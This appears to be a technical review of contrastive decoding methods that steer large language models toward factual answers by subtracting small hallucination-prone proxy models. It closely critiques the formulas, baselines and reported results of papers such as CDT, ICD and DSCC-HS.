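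The paper describes the loss as a reward for avoiding the correct answer, but the formula gives that reward only if w is negative. For any w above 0, the model still lowers its loss by making the correct answer more likely, and at w = 0 the answer tokens don't count toward the loss. The paper's account of the experiments treats w = 0 as ordinary training with no penalty, which contradicts the formula, so the code may have used a different loss from the printed one.

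With Llama 2 7B Chat as the target, DHI scored 41.9 on MC1 and 72.6 on MC2. Its average across MC1, MC2 and MC3 (the share of true answers that outscore every false one) was 53.2. Guo and colleagues report an average of 50.5 for ICD, but their MC1 for it is 40.5, far below the 46.32 that Zhang and colleagues published. With Zhang and colleagues' figures, ICD averages 52.2 and DHI's lead shrinks from 2.7 points to 1.0. DHI's MC1 is about what Zhang and colleagues got by subtracting an untuned base model.

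The changed loss also seems to contribute little. Without it, the average was still 51.4, compared with 40.1 for the unsteered target. If that version trained on the same true sentences, subtracting a model tuned on the truth worked almost as well as subtracting one that DHI tuned to avoid the truth. However, the description of the training data is inconsistent and at one point mentions 10,000 false pairs. The biography test, where DHI scored 68.1 and ICD 66.3, doesn't show whether a model can learn to hallucinate from true text, because the training data were again 3,500 biographies that ChatGPT had falsified.

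*HICD* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) induces errors without any tuning. It spreads the model's attention evenly over the preceding text in selected parts of the network, then subtracts the disturbed output. With Llama 2 7B, MC2 on TruthfulQA rose from 43.30 to 51.28 but MC1 fell from 28.51 to 23.99, so some induced errors are evidently not much use for steering.

### Training both sides

*Comparator-driven decoding*, or CDT, trains a truthful model as well as a hallucinatory one. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Factuality in Large Language Models via Decoding-Time Hallucinatory and Truthful Comparators*, combine them with the target as follows:

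p̃(i) ∝ p(i) × p⁺(i)^a / p⁻(i)^b

When a and b are equal, this is the steering formula with α set to their shared value. Separate exponents let an operator give one model more weight than the other. CDT also applies a plausibility cut-off.

Both comparators start from the base version of Llama 2 7B, and the main target is Llama 2 7B Chat, so the CDT experiments don't test whether models much smaller than the target can steer it. The training data consist of 30,000 instructions from HaluEval, each with a true and a false response, and 10,000 general instructions for which Yang and colleagues added false responses. Because both comparators are trained on the same instructions, differences in topic should largely cancel, though differences in length and authorship may not.

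The hallucinatory comparator learns from the false responses in the usual way. Yang and colleagues found that the truthful one overfitted when they trained it the same way on true responses, and they added an adversarial step. For an instruction x with false response y⁻, they compute how the training loss L on that false response changes with the numbers that represent the words of x. They then shift these numbers by a small amount in that direction:

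P = ε ∇ₓL(x, y⁻) / ‖∇ₓL(x, y⁻)‖

Here ε sets the size of the shift P. The model must then learn the true response from the shifted instruction, even though the shift is linked to the false response. Removing this step lowered MC1 from 50.74 to 49.57.

Each comparator also has four LoRA adapters instead of one, because mistakes in a summary differ from mistakes in a trivia answer. Yang and colleagues sort the training instructions into 32 clusters by the target's internal representation of them. For a new instruction, the software finds the nearest cluster centre and mixes it with the instruction's own representation. A small gating layer turns the result into a weight for each adapter, and their weighted outputs add up:

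output = (c / r) Σₙ Gₙ(x) Eₙ(x)

Eₙ is the n-th adapter, Gₙ is its weight, r is the width of the adapters, and c is a constant. Replacing the mixture with a single adapter gave an MC1 of 48.82. CDT still has most of its advantage over the unsteered target without either refinement.

Steering with both comparators raised the target's MC1 score from 37.62 to 50.74, compared with 46.32 for ICD. Training the target directly on the same true responses lowered its score to 35.02, and training it to prefer the true responses over the false ones left the score almost unchanged at 37.98. On this test, the data helped far more when used to train the comparators than when used to train the target.

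### Which side does the work

Yang and colleagues removed each comparator in turn. The middle column below again shows TruthfulQA scores. The last column comes from a test in which the model judges whether replies in a dialogue contain hallucinations. F1 combines the share of the model's positive verdicts that are right with the share of positive cases it finds.

| Version | TruthfulQA MC1 | Judging replies, F1 |
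|---|---|---|
| Unsteered target | 37.62 | 51.58 |
| Truthful comparator only | 39.53 | 62.05 |
| Hallucinatory comparator only | 48.38 | 54.61 |
| Both | 50.74 | 65.77 |
| Both, "chat version" on the truthful side | 50.67 | 65.75 |
| Both, "chat version" on the hallucinatory side | 48.36 | 64.03 |

On TruthfulQA, most of the improvement comes from the hallucinatory comparator. Using it alone adds 10.76 points, using the truthful comparator alone adds 1.91, and using both adds 13.12, so the two effects are roughly additive. The hallucinatory comparator's larger effect fits the results of ICD, which achieves most of the improvement without a truthful comparator. It also makes sense for a test of popular misconceptions, where the target model's problem is that it gives too much probability to a false answer.

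The judging test is poor evidence for the truthful comparator, although its results appear to favour it. If half the replies are positive cases, a system that always answered "positive" would have an F1 of 66.7, slightly more than CDT's. CDT found 94% of the positive cases, but its overall accuracy was only 50.16%. On a companion test where exactly half of the responses were false, its accuracy was 46.83%, worse than random guessing. Steering seems to have changed how readily the model gives one of the verdicts more than it improved its judgement. The truthful comparator also contributed more than the hallucinating one in a summarisation test, though that test measured similarity to a reference summary, which is not quite the same as factuality.

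The rows marked "chat version" bear on whether a factual proxy needs to be trained at all. If the phrase means an ordinary chat model with no truth training, that model did about as well as the comparator trained to be factual (50.67 against 50.74). The formula would then contain the target twice, and it would rank tokens the same way as using the hallucinatory comparator alone with a smaller b. Adding the factual side would therefore only change the steering strength.

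The phrase more likely means that Yang and colleagues tuned the comparator from the chat model instead of the base model. Using an ordinary chat model on the hallucinatory side would subtract the target from itself, and a score as high as 48.36 would then be hard to explain. On this reading, the choice of starting model hardly matters for the truthful side, and the evidence that truth training helps is the difference between 48.38 and 50.74, or about 19 questions out of 817. Some of that difference might come from retuning b, since removing one side changes the balance of the formula.

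### When true answers make a model less truthful

Training a model on true answers can make it less factual. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 3,500 true biographies from Wikipedia, and its FActScore fell from 63.8 to 28.7. The share of people it would write about rose from 37.5% to 99.5%.

The proposed explanation is *behaviour cloning*. Every training example shows a confident biography, even when the model has no information about the person, so the model learns to write one for anyone, imitating the form of a true answer without having the facts.

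The two FActScores cover different people, because the original model declined most requests and presumably kept to names it knew. The figures still allow a rough count of claims per 100 requests. Supported claims fell from about 1,090 before training to about 840 after it, while unsupported claims more than tripled, from about 620 to about 2,090.

A similar experiment in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* had a milder result. Llama 2 7B Chat went from 31.6% supported claims to 32.9% after training on text from Wikipedia, but it had declined no requests before training. The scores after training were similar in the two studies, about 29% and 33%, even though the people and the fact-checking software were different. Much of the drop that Zhang and colleagues observed may come from the model no longer declining requests.

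Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied another kind of damage, in which a model gets facts wrong after training that it knew before. Most of their experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is close in size to the proxies in DSCC-HS. They asked the model each question 20 times, with a different prompt each time. A fact counted as known if the model was right every time and as unknown if it was never right. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts that were not in the training data.

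In the first pass or two through the data, the model learned the question format and got 93% of the test facts right. As it then learned the unknown facts, its accuracy dropped by about 15 points. Training on known facts alone did not cause this drop.

| Training method | New facts learned | Test facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
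| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Standard, known facts only | none in training | 95.8% |

*Self-distillation* is their main remedy. The model first trains on known facts for one pass, and the researchers freeze a copy of it. Training then continues on all the facts with an extra term in the loss:

L = L_task + λ L_distill

The added term grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy. The model can still learn that a certain town is in Greece, but the term penalizes any general shift in its output. With this term, the loss of known facts shrank from about 15 points to about 2.

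Their other remedy is to train only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and freeze the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The model then learned the format but almost none of the new facts. Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, a realistic set of instructions, where standard training lowered factual accuracy by 7.4 points, self-distillation by 1.7 and attention-only training by 0.9.

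Kaplan and colleagues doubt that behaviour cloning explains this forgetting. They taught the model facts about invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes as names. If practice at answering unfamiliar questions caused the forgetting, both kinds of name should have produced it. But after the model was taught a million new facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece apparently alters what the model has stored about Milan, because the two names have similar internal representations.

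This is convincing for facts the model had already learned. It doesn't rule out behaviour cloning in the biography experiment, because Kaplan and colleagues did not measure how often a model attempts questions it can't answer. A factual proxy could both forget some facts and guess at others.

The same interference might help the hallucination-prone proxy by spreading its errors beyond the training set. Learning false facts about some people and places could corrupt the model's stored facts about similar ones. None of these studies tested this. ICD may not depend on such interference, since Zhang and colleagues placed their LoRA adapters only in attention layers, where Kaplan and colleagues saw almost no learning of new facts.

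### What a 1B factual proxy can safely learn

If a proxy with 1 billion parameters resembles the small Gemma model, it will not have learned many of the true answers in a general training set. The mismatch is worse when the answers come from a teacher model that has learned more facts. Zheng used GPT-4o mini to generate some of the true answers for DSCC-HS, and these may contain facts that a 1B Llama model has not learned.

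The findings of Kaplan and colleagues suggest that Zheng avoids part of the danger, perhaps by accident. The LoRA adapters in DSCC-HS change only the query and value matrices in the attention layers. When Kaplan and colleagues trained either of these alone, the 1.5B model learned less than 1% of the new facts and kept about 90% of the test facts. A proxy trained this way is unlikely to forget much or to learn many new facts, so its contribution to the offset has to come mostly from facts it already held and from changes in how it answers.

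Self-distillation would be the better choice if the proxy has to learn a narrow subject, such as a company's products. The frozen copy could also keep the factual proxy's style close to the original model's. That would have a drawback, though, because the hallucination-prone proxy's style would still change unless it had the same constraint.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* offers a different solution, which is to train a model on its own text after removing claims that are probably false. A 7B model writes ten texts about each subject, and software splits them into single claims. A small classifier uses the model's internal activity to predict whether each claim is true. The researchers remove the claims predicted to be false, merge the rest into a new text and train the model on it. They keep the number of claims equal across the main methods, so that no method gains an advantage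 from shorter texts.

For Llama 2 7B Chat on biographies, this raised the share of supported claims from 31.6% to 65.9%, but the number of claims per answer fell from 78 to about 13, and the model declined 12% of requests. Checking the model's own texts against Wikipedia instead raised the share to 60.5%, even though the resulting training data were more accurate. Random deletion raised it to 42.2%.

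The training data for a factual proxy should be filtered with the proxy's own beliefs, because filtering with those of the target or GPT-4o mini would leave in facts unfamiliar to the proxy. But a 1B model may have few beliefs worth keeping. Even for the 7B Llama 2, the classifier rejected every claim in the Wikipedia biographies, leaving nothing to train on. When all the claims about a subject are rejected, the method substitutes a refusal. A 1B proxy trained on many refusals would raise the score of "I'm sorry" in the offset, and the target could start declining questions it would have answered correctly. Dropping the refusal examples seems safer for steering.

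Training the proxy only on facts it knows well can also make it worse at recalling facts it knows weakly. Kaplan and colleagues tracked facts that their 1.5B model held so weakly that the right answer was initially never its first choice. When tested again early in training, the model got about 15% of these right. Training only on well-known facts reduced this to 4 or 5%, whereas standard training on the mixed set left it at about 14%. Weakly held facts may be exactly what a small proxy can contribute, because steering can use a slight preference for the true answer even when the proxy would not choose that answer. Accuracy scores do not measure such preferences directly, so the loss for steering could be smaller or larger than these figures suggest.

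The truthful side added little in CDT, so an untuned small model is a serious alternative to a factual proxy. It avoids the damage from training on unfamiliar facts, but the length and tone shared by two tuned models would no longer cancel out. A factual proxy trained lightly on true answers to the same questions, with matching length and style, could be worth using for that cancelling alone, even if it learned no new facts.

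## Two 1B Llama models steering Qwen3-8B

In Dynamic Self-reinforcing Calibration for Hallucination Suppression (DSCC-HS), Zheng makes both proxies from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and uses them to steer Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The reported gains are large, with accuracy on TruthfulQA rising from 27.42% to 49.82%. However, the training loss as printed can't produce the factual proxy the text describes, and several results are hard to reconcile with each other.

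### The training data

The data start from *FELM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a collection built for testing programs that detect factual errors. It has 847 questions with answers from ChatGPT. Annotators checked each answer piece by piece and found at least one error in a third of the answers. Only 184 of the questions are about world knowledge, while 402 are about maths or reasoning.

Zheng used GPT-4o mini to enlarge this set in three ways:

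- It reworded each question three times.
- It wrote a false version of each correct answer, with one key error and the same style and level of detail. The example in the instructions moves Steve Jobs's birthplace from San Francisco to Los Angeles.
- It wrote one true and one false answer to questions from CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge.

The second is good design, because the two answers differ in little except the wrong fact. The CommonsenseQA instructions have no such rule about style or length. In their example, the true answer (people cut paper with scissors) has 7 words, and the false one (they use a knife) has 14 because it adds a reason. The maths questions are also an odd fit, since a calculation error is not much like a misremembered birthplace. That may matter less than it seems, because Zhang and colleagues found that false summaries and false dialogue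 worked about as well as false answers in ICD.

Zheng doesn't give the size of the final set but reports a random split of 80% for training and 20% for validation. If the split came after the rewording, as the description implies, the two sets could contain different wordings of the same question. Validation would then partly test the proxy on questions it was trained on.

### Training the two proxies

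Zheng first trains the hallucination-prone proxy by putting the words "Please provide a fictional or untrue answer" before each question and fine-tuning it on the false answers, and then freezes it.

The factual proxy goes through three rounds of training. LoRA, with rank 8, adjusts about 850,000 numbers, which is less than 0.1% of the model. At each step the software computes three lists of logits:

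- z⁰, from the untrained Llama model, which sees the plain question
- z⁺, from the factual proxy, which sees the question after a request for a truthful and accurate answer
- z⁻, from the frozen hallucination-prone proxy, which sees the question after the request for an untrue one

The loss compares them:

L = ‖z⁰ − z⁺‖² − ‖z⁰ − z⁻‖²

Each term is the sum of squared differences over the whole vocabulary. After each pass through the data, Zheng measures how often the proxy's answers exactly match the true ones in the validation set, and takes the best version into the next round.

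Exact matching is a strange test for this data because the answers in FELM average more than 80 tokens, and a model will almost never reproduce an answer that long word for word. Unless Zheng compared only short final answers, most scores would be close to zero, and the choice between versions would be close to random.

### What the printed loss would do

Minimising the loss pulls the factual proxy toward the untrained model, although Zheng writes that it moves the proxy away, in the direction opposite to the hallucination-prone proxy. The untrained model and the hallucination-prone proxy are both frozen, so the second term is constant for each question and has no effect on training. Training therefore minimises only the squared distance between the factual proxy and the untrained model, which is smallest when the two are identical.

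In the Boardwalk example, the untrained model's logits for Oasis, Blur and Pulp were 2, 2.5 and 1. The factual proxy's were 3, 2 and 1, and the hallucination-prone proxy's were 1.5, 3 and 1. The first term is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 and the second is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so the loss is 0.75. If the factual proxy's logits return to 2, 2.5 and 1, it no longer ranks Oasis first, and the loss falls to −0.5.

The correct answer, Oasis, doesn't affect the loss because it doesn't appear in the formula. The procedure uses it only in the exact-match test. Minimising the loss teaches the factual proxy to treat a question prefixed with a request for truth exactly as the untrained model treats the plain question, so the proxy learns to ignore the request.

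A flipped sign is the obvious suspect, but flipping it would not be enough. Maximising the distance would push the factual proxy away from the untrained model in no particular direction and without limit. Adding the same constant to every logit would count as progress, although softmax cancels it. To get the behaviour in the text, the loss would need a term that contains both proxies, such as the product

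(z⁺ − z⁰) · (z⁻ − z⁰)

This is negative when the two proxies have moved in opposite directions from the untrained model. Even then, "factual" would mean only "unlike the hallucination-prone proxy".

Zheng computes the logits at the final token of the prompt, where the model chooses the first token of its answer. In an answer that begins "Steve Jobs was born in", the fact comes several tokens later, so the training loss doesn't cover it unless the code appends the answers to the prompts.

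DSCC-HS might still work with the loss as printed. The factual proxy would stay close to the untrained Llama, and the offset would be roughly the untrained model minus the hallucination-prone one. In CDT, Yang and colleagues got most of their TruthfulQA gain from the hallucinatory side alone. But if the factual proxy barely changed, its three rounds of training should add almost nothing, and Zheng reports that they add a great deal. The most charitable reading is that the code used a different loss.

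### Different prompts in training and in use

In the equations, all three models receive the same text, without either prefix, when the proxies steer Qwen3-8B. The software adds the offset at α = 1 to the tokens shared by both vocabularies, applies no plausibility cut-off, and samples the next token from the resulting probabilities.

Dropping the prefixes is a risk, mainly for the hallucination-prone proxy. It learned to write false answers *when asked for them*, which an ordinary chat model can already do to some extent, and it may try to answer a plain question correctly. Some of its tendency to answer falsely probably carries over, but nobody has measured how much.

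Keeping the prefixes would be easy. The software combines only the models' logits, so each model can have its own prompt, and the target's prompt doesn't need to include a request for falsehoods. Perhaps Zheng kept the prefixes and simplified the published equations.

### The reported results

Zheng tested DSCC-HS on TruthfulQA and on BioGEN, a set of requests for biographies. The table below gives percentages. "True" and "informative" refer to short free-form answers.

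| Method | TruthfulQA accuracy | True | Informative | True × informative | Biography FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered Qwen3-8B | 27.42 | 30.80 | 96.30 | 29.66 | 31.74 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.25 | 47.60 | – | – | 31.74 |
| ITI | 31.95 | 52.26 | – | – | – |
| DoLa | 34.27 | 51.65 | 97.80 | 50.51 | 33.45 |
| Zero-Resource | 37.70 | 50.80 | 97.44 | 49.49 | 34.05 |
| Self-alignment | 47.49 | 51.40 | 97.26 | 49.99 | 35.80 |
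| FactTune-MC | – | – | – | – | 41.25 |
| DSCC-HS | 49.82 | 52.14 | 96.94 | 50.54 | 46.50 |

ITI (inference-time intervention) shifts the model's internal activity in directions associated with truth, and DoLa contrasts the outputs of different layers. Self-alignment trains the model on its own judgements of whether its answers are true. FactTune-MC trains it to prefer answers that it gives consistently. Zero-Resource is meant to prevent hallucination without extra training data.

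DSCC-HS got 183 more questions right than the unsteered model and 19 more than self-alignment. Its lead was clearer on the biographies, where it scored 5.25 points higher than FactTune-MC.

The free-form answers are less impressive. Every method except plain fine-tuning raised the share of true answers to between 50% and 53%, and DSCC-HS was one question behind ITI. Zheng calls DSCC-HS's combined score the highest, but it beats DoLa's by only 0.03 points, equivalent to a quarter of one question. Since DoLa does as well without any extra models, there is no reason to run two of them on this test.

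Zheng also reports that the factual consistency rate rose from 97.0 to 99.2 and the hallucination score fell from 3.0 to 0.8. The two add up to exactly 100 in every row of every table that reports both, so they are one measure and count as one piece of evidence, even though the first is supposedly a new measure based on keywords and the second comes from a classifier called HHEM.

A simple explanation is that Zheng may have used HHEM for both columns and described one of them wrongly. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, HHEM gives a text a single score between 0 (hallucinated) and 1 (consistent). Vectara, the company behind HHEM, publishes a leaderboard with a "hallucination rate" and a "factual consistency rate" that add up to 100 in the same way.

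Whatever the columns measure, a hallucination score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 0.8% of answers are false. The unsteered model scores only 3.0, although 69% of its free-form answers fail the truthfulness test. With steering, nearly half still fail.

The biography results also include "correctness" and "incorrectness" columns, which are harder to interpret. For the unsteered model, the values are 84.77 and 18.06, which add up to 102.83, so they can't be the shares of correct and incorrect claims. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (2024), the source of the self-alignment baseline, used the same labels for the number of correct and incorrect facts per biography. But if these values were counts, they would imply a FActScore of 82% instead of 31.74%. They may come from a separate grader that Zheng doesn't describe.

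### Taking the method apart

Zheng also removed parts of the method in turn and tested the proxies after each round of training. The second column restates the text's description of each version in terms of the offset.

| Version | Steering offset | TruthfulQA accuracy | Biography FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered Qwen3-8B | none | 27.42 | 31.74 |
| Untrained Llama as both proxies (round 0) | z⁰ − z⁰ = 0 | 38.15 | 36.82 |
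| After round 1 | z⁺ − z⁻ | 42.45 | 39.12 |
| After round 2 | z⁺ − z⁻ | 47.18 | 44.03 |
| After round 3 (full method) | z⁺ − z⁻ | 49.82 | 46.50 |
| Untrained Llama as the model subtracted | z⁺ − z⁰ | 44.67 | 41.08 |
| Factual proxy answering alone | no target model | 41.03 | 38.95 |

The second row can't be right as described. If both proxies are the same untrained model and are given the same text, their logits are identical. The offset is then zero for every token, and Qwen3-8B should score 27.42, as it does without steering. The reported score is 38.15, which is nearly 11 points, or about 88 questions, higher. Random sampling of tokens might change the score by two or three points, which is too little to explain the difference.

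One innocent explanation is that the software did use the prefixes at inference. Two copies of the same Llama model give different logits when one is asked for truth and the other for falsehood, so the offset would not be zero. But the gain seems too large for the prefixes alone to explain. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted a model they had merely prompted to give false answers, accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose by only 0.25 points.

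More likely, the second row used the trained hallucination-prone proxy. Zheng's account is contradictory, since according to the caption all the training rounds used the frozen hallucination-prone proxy, but the row for round 0 lists the untrained Llama. If the caption is right, the offset was z⁰ − z⁻, and subtracting the hallucination-prone proxy raised accuracy by 10.73 points even though the factual proxy was untrained. That is close to the 10.76 points that the hallucinatory comparator alone added in CDT, though the target models differ.

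This reading makes the results reasonably consistent, with the hallucination-prone side alone adding about 11 points, the factual side alone about 17, and both together 22. The factual side's larger gain is surprising because its loss, as printed, leaves the factual proxy unchanged from its starting point. In CDT, the truthful comparator alone added only about 2 points.

If neither explanation holds, 38.15 may be the unsteered model's score under these test conditions. Steering would then add 11.67 points to accuracy, about half the headline gain, and 9.68 points to FActScore instead of 14.76.

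The last row is also strange, because the 1-billion-parameter factual proxy alone beats the unsteered 8-billion-parameter model by 13.61 points on TruthfulQA. This is possible because TruthfulQA tests popular misconceptions, and a small model may have learned fewer of them. The proxy also leads by 7.21 points on biographies, which is harder to explain because biographies depend on stored facts and a 1B model has few. It may have made fewer and safer claims, but Zheng doesn't report how many it made. Alternatively, the unsteered model's score may be too low.

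The text also disagrees with the tables in places. Zheng writes that training starts from an accuracy of 37.70, a FActScore of 34.05 and an incorrectness of 15.11, while the table has 38.15, 36.82 and 16.73. The three figures in the text match the Zero-Resource baseline, so they probably come from the wrong row. Without training, the hallucination score is 1.9 in the text and 2.5 in the table. When the untrained Llama replaces the hallucination-prone proxy, the score rises by 0.5 in the text and 0.8 in the table. These look like slips or leftovers from an earlier draft, and none of them changes the main result.

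### Is the unsteered score too low?

Zheng calls the target "Qwen3-8B-Instruct" in one place and a pre-trained model in another, which could be two different models. Alibaba's Qwen team offers Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had only the first stage of training, on general text, and Qwen3-8B, which has also learned to follow instructions. A model card on NVIDIA's site uses the "Instruct" label for Qwen3-8B, so Zheng's label probably refers to that model too.

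The ordinary model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, and this thinking mode is on by default, according to Qwen's documentation. With thinking on, the two Llama proxies would steer the reasoning as well as the answer, although their training data contain no such reasoning. Zheng doesn't state which mode was used. *Accept or Repair*, a 2026 paper on contrastive decoding, notes in one sentence that its Qwen3 models ran with thinking disabled.

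Whatever the variant, an accuracy of 27.42% is not suspicious in itself if Zheng scored the test by MC1. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an MC1 of 28.15% for Qwen3-8B, less than a point higher. This match is weak support, though, because in the same table DoLa raises MC1 to 88.00% and cuts MC2 from 80.60% to 17.38%, which suggests that the scoring is unusual.

The choice of MC1 can't explain why the unsteered model's free-form answers were truthful only 30.80% of the time. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older model of the same size, answered 66% of 100 TruthfulQA questions truthfully. Neither DoLa nor ITI improved the share of answers that were both true and informative in that study, but in Zheng's table both methods raise the share of true answers by more than 20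 points. Different graders could explain some of these differences, but a weak baseline would also leave every method more room to improve.

The one sample biography supports the same conclusion. In the unsteered Qwen3-8B output, Steve Jobs was born in "Appleworth, Ontario", worked for "Apple's printing press" and designed the iPhone in 2004. A properly configured Qwen3-8B would probably not get such basic facts wrong. The steered version is about twice as long and mostly right, though it calls the Macintosh the first personal computer with a graphical interface, when Apple's Lisa had come out a year earlier.

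### Figures shared with an older table

Some of the baseline figures also appear in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, which tested LLaMA-7B, a much older model from Meta. The table compares the percentages of informative answers.

| Method | LLaMA-7B, 2024 | Qwen3-8B, Zheng |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 96.30 | 96.30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | blank | blank |
| ITI | blank | blank |
| DoLa | 98.30 | 97.80 |
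| Self-alignment | 97.26 | 97.26 |

The unsteered models are also close on truthful answers (30.40% and 30.80%) and on accuracy (25.60% and 27.42%). The older paper took its fine-tuning and ITI figures from earlier publications, which may be why two cells are blank. Zheng says that all the baselines were implemented for the new study, so the same blanks there are harder to explain. DSCC-HS also has the same FActScore (46.50) and share of requests answered (99.00%) as the older paper's best biography result, for Llama 2 7B.

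A percentage of 817 questions must correspond to a whole number of answers, and only about one in twelve random percentages with two decimals would. All seven accuracies in Zheng's main results do (for example, 27.42% is 224 questions and 49.82% is 407), which is decent evidence that they come from real runs on the full test. The informative shares of 96.30% and 97.26% don't correspond to whole numbers of answers, and neither do the accuracies for the altered versions and for rounds 0 to 2.

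Averages over several runs could produce such figures. Zheng may also have reused the older table and left some of its values unchanged. The accuracy gain would still hold in that case, but the free-form baseline would be wrong, and so would the combined score that depends on it.

### Test questions in the training data

The proxies probably saw some of the test questions during training. Chen and colleagues took "a big part" of FELM's 184 world-knowledge questions from TruthfulQA, and Zheng doesn't mention removing them. The random split would not have kept them out of training either. If each question has four wordings and each wording has an 80% chance of being in the training set, at least one will be there 99.8% of the time.

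Direct overlap is unlikely to explain the whole gain. If half of the 184 questions came from TruthfulQA and steering corrected every one, accuracy would rise by about 11 points, half of the reported increase. Kaplan and colleagues also found that adapters in the query and value matrices learn few new facts. But the proxies could learn to handle TruthfulQA's style of misleading question, which would help on the rest of the test and might partly explain why the factual proxy does so well alone. The overlap has no obvious bearing on the biographies.

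The code would show which loss Zheng used, whether the proxies received the prefixes at inference, and how Zheng ran the unsteered model. The paper doesn't link to code or trained proxies, and there appears to be no corrected version or independent replication.

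## What a small pair can pass on to a larger model

Zheng's results do not settle whether two 1B models can make an 8B model more truthful. Like proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning, the method relies on the premise that the change training makes to a small model is roughly the change a large model needs. Mitchell and colleagues derived this premise, and other groups have since tested it with different kinds of training. The tests show that a small pair can pass on habits, such as answering in a certain form or checking one's work, but there is less evidence that it can pass on facts.

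### Fine-tuning as a reward

The derivation starts from a common description of fine-tuning. A model earns a reward r(x, y) for answering question x with y, and it pays a penalty for moving away from its untuned version. Training looks for the model π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the untuned model, KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and β sets the price of moving. The problem has a known solution:

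π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the total of the numerators over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. The tuned model is the untuned model with its answers reweighted so that those with higher rewards get a larger boost.

The equation also works backwards. For any tuned model and its untuned version, some reward makes the tuned model the exact solution:

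r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

This is the *implicit reward*, and it exists even if training used no rewards, for example if the model only imitated sample answers. If tuning made an answer four times as likely, its implicit reward is β × log 4, or about 1.39β.

Emulated fine-tuning computes this reward from a small tuned model and its untuned version, then applies it to a large untuned model:

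steered(y | x) ∝ large untuned(y | x) × small tuned(y | x) / small untuned(y | x)

The steps before this last one are algebra, but borrowing the small model's reward is an assumption. The algebra guarantees only that the result is what the large model would become if someone trained it on that reward. The reward may not suit the large model. For example, a small proxy could pass on refusals to a target that knows the answer.

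The derivation also shows that raising the ratio to the power α, the steering strength, has the same effect as dividing β, the penalty for moving away from the untuned model, by α. Steering at α = 2 therefore emulates training with half that penalty.

### Normalising each token separately

These formulas describe whole answers, so applying them exactly requires computing Z(x), a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10²²⁵ possible answers of 50 tokens. Mitchell and colleagues therefore apply the ratio to one token at a time and rescale the probabilities of the candidates for that position so that they sum to one. All the text-generating steering methods in earlier sections do the same.

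The shortcut can change the result. Suppose a target model opens its reply to the Boardwalk question with either "The band was" or "I don't know", each half the time. To keep the sums short, count each opening as a single token. The small pair has no preference between the openings, so its ratio is 1 for both. After "The band was", the target gives Oasis and Blur 50% each, and the pair's ratio is 5 for Oasis and 0.5 for Blur. (The numbers are invented.)

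| Reply | Unsteered | Each token rescaled | Whole answer rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The band was Oasis | 25% | 45.5% | 66.7% |
| The band was Blur | 25% | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| I don't know | 50% | 50% | 26.7% |

Rescaling each token leaves the opening at 50–50, because the pair is neutral at that point. If the whole answer is rescaled instead, "The band was" becomes more likely, since it leads to a word with a high reward. Token-by-token steering corrects the name of the band once the target has begun to answer, but it doesn't make the target more likely to begin, because it doesn't account for the rewards of later tokens.

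The two columns would agree if the target were identical to the model being subtracted. The total at each position is the sum of p(i) × p⁺(i) / p⁻(i). When p equals p⁻, this reduces to the sum of p⁺(i), which is 1, so nothing needs rescaling. The more the target differs from the subtracted model, the further these totals can be from 1, so an untuned small model that resembles the target should keep the error small. A hallucination-prone proxy is meant to differ from the target, which probably makes the approximation worse.

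### When the subtracted model is tuned to hallucinate

When the second proxy is hallucination-prone rather than untuned, the target is steered by the implicit reward of factual tuning minus that of hallucination tuning. The derivation still holds because it works for any reward. However, a tuned-minus-untuned pair applied to the small untuned model gives exactly the small tuned model, which can be tested, and this check is lost with two oppositely tuned proxies because they produce a model that nobody has trained. In the earlier Boardwalk example, the factual proxy alone gives Oasis 67%, while the untuned small model steered by both proxies gives it 82%. The extra 15 points help if the pair favors the correct answer but do harm if it doesn't.

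The outcome also becomes harder to judge. Researchers can compare proxy-tuning with a large model that had the same training as the small one, but they have no such comparison for the difference between two rewards unless someone trains a large model on that difference.

In their closest test, Mitchell and colleagues tuned one Llama 2 7B model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then averaged the two implicit rewards with weights λ and 1 − λ. Changing λ traded helpfulness against harmlessness smoothly, without retraining. Applying the mixture to the 70B base model improved the trade-off, giving more of one for the same amount of the other. This suggests that implicit rewards can be combined by arithmetic. However, the mixtures all lay between two trained models, and subtracting the reward for hallucination goes outside that range.

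### Where emulated fine-tuning got its facts

Mitchell and colleagues studied what a model gains from each stage of training. They used three model families, Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon, with small models of 7B and large ones of 65B to 180B. In each family they compared the small tuned model, the large tuned model, and two hybrids. One hybrid applied the small models' tuning difference to the large base model, and the other applied the large models' tuning difference to the small base model. All four answered 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and GPT-4 rated the answers.

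On a scale where the small tuned model is at 0% and the large tuned model is at 100%, the large base model with the small model's tuning reached nearly 70% for factuality. The small base model with the large model's tuning gained mainly in helpfulness. These results are from 2023 and the models are now old, but the design is good because it separates the scale of the base model from the scale of the tuning, which usually increase together.

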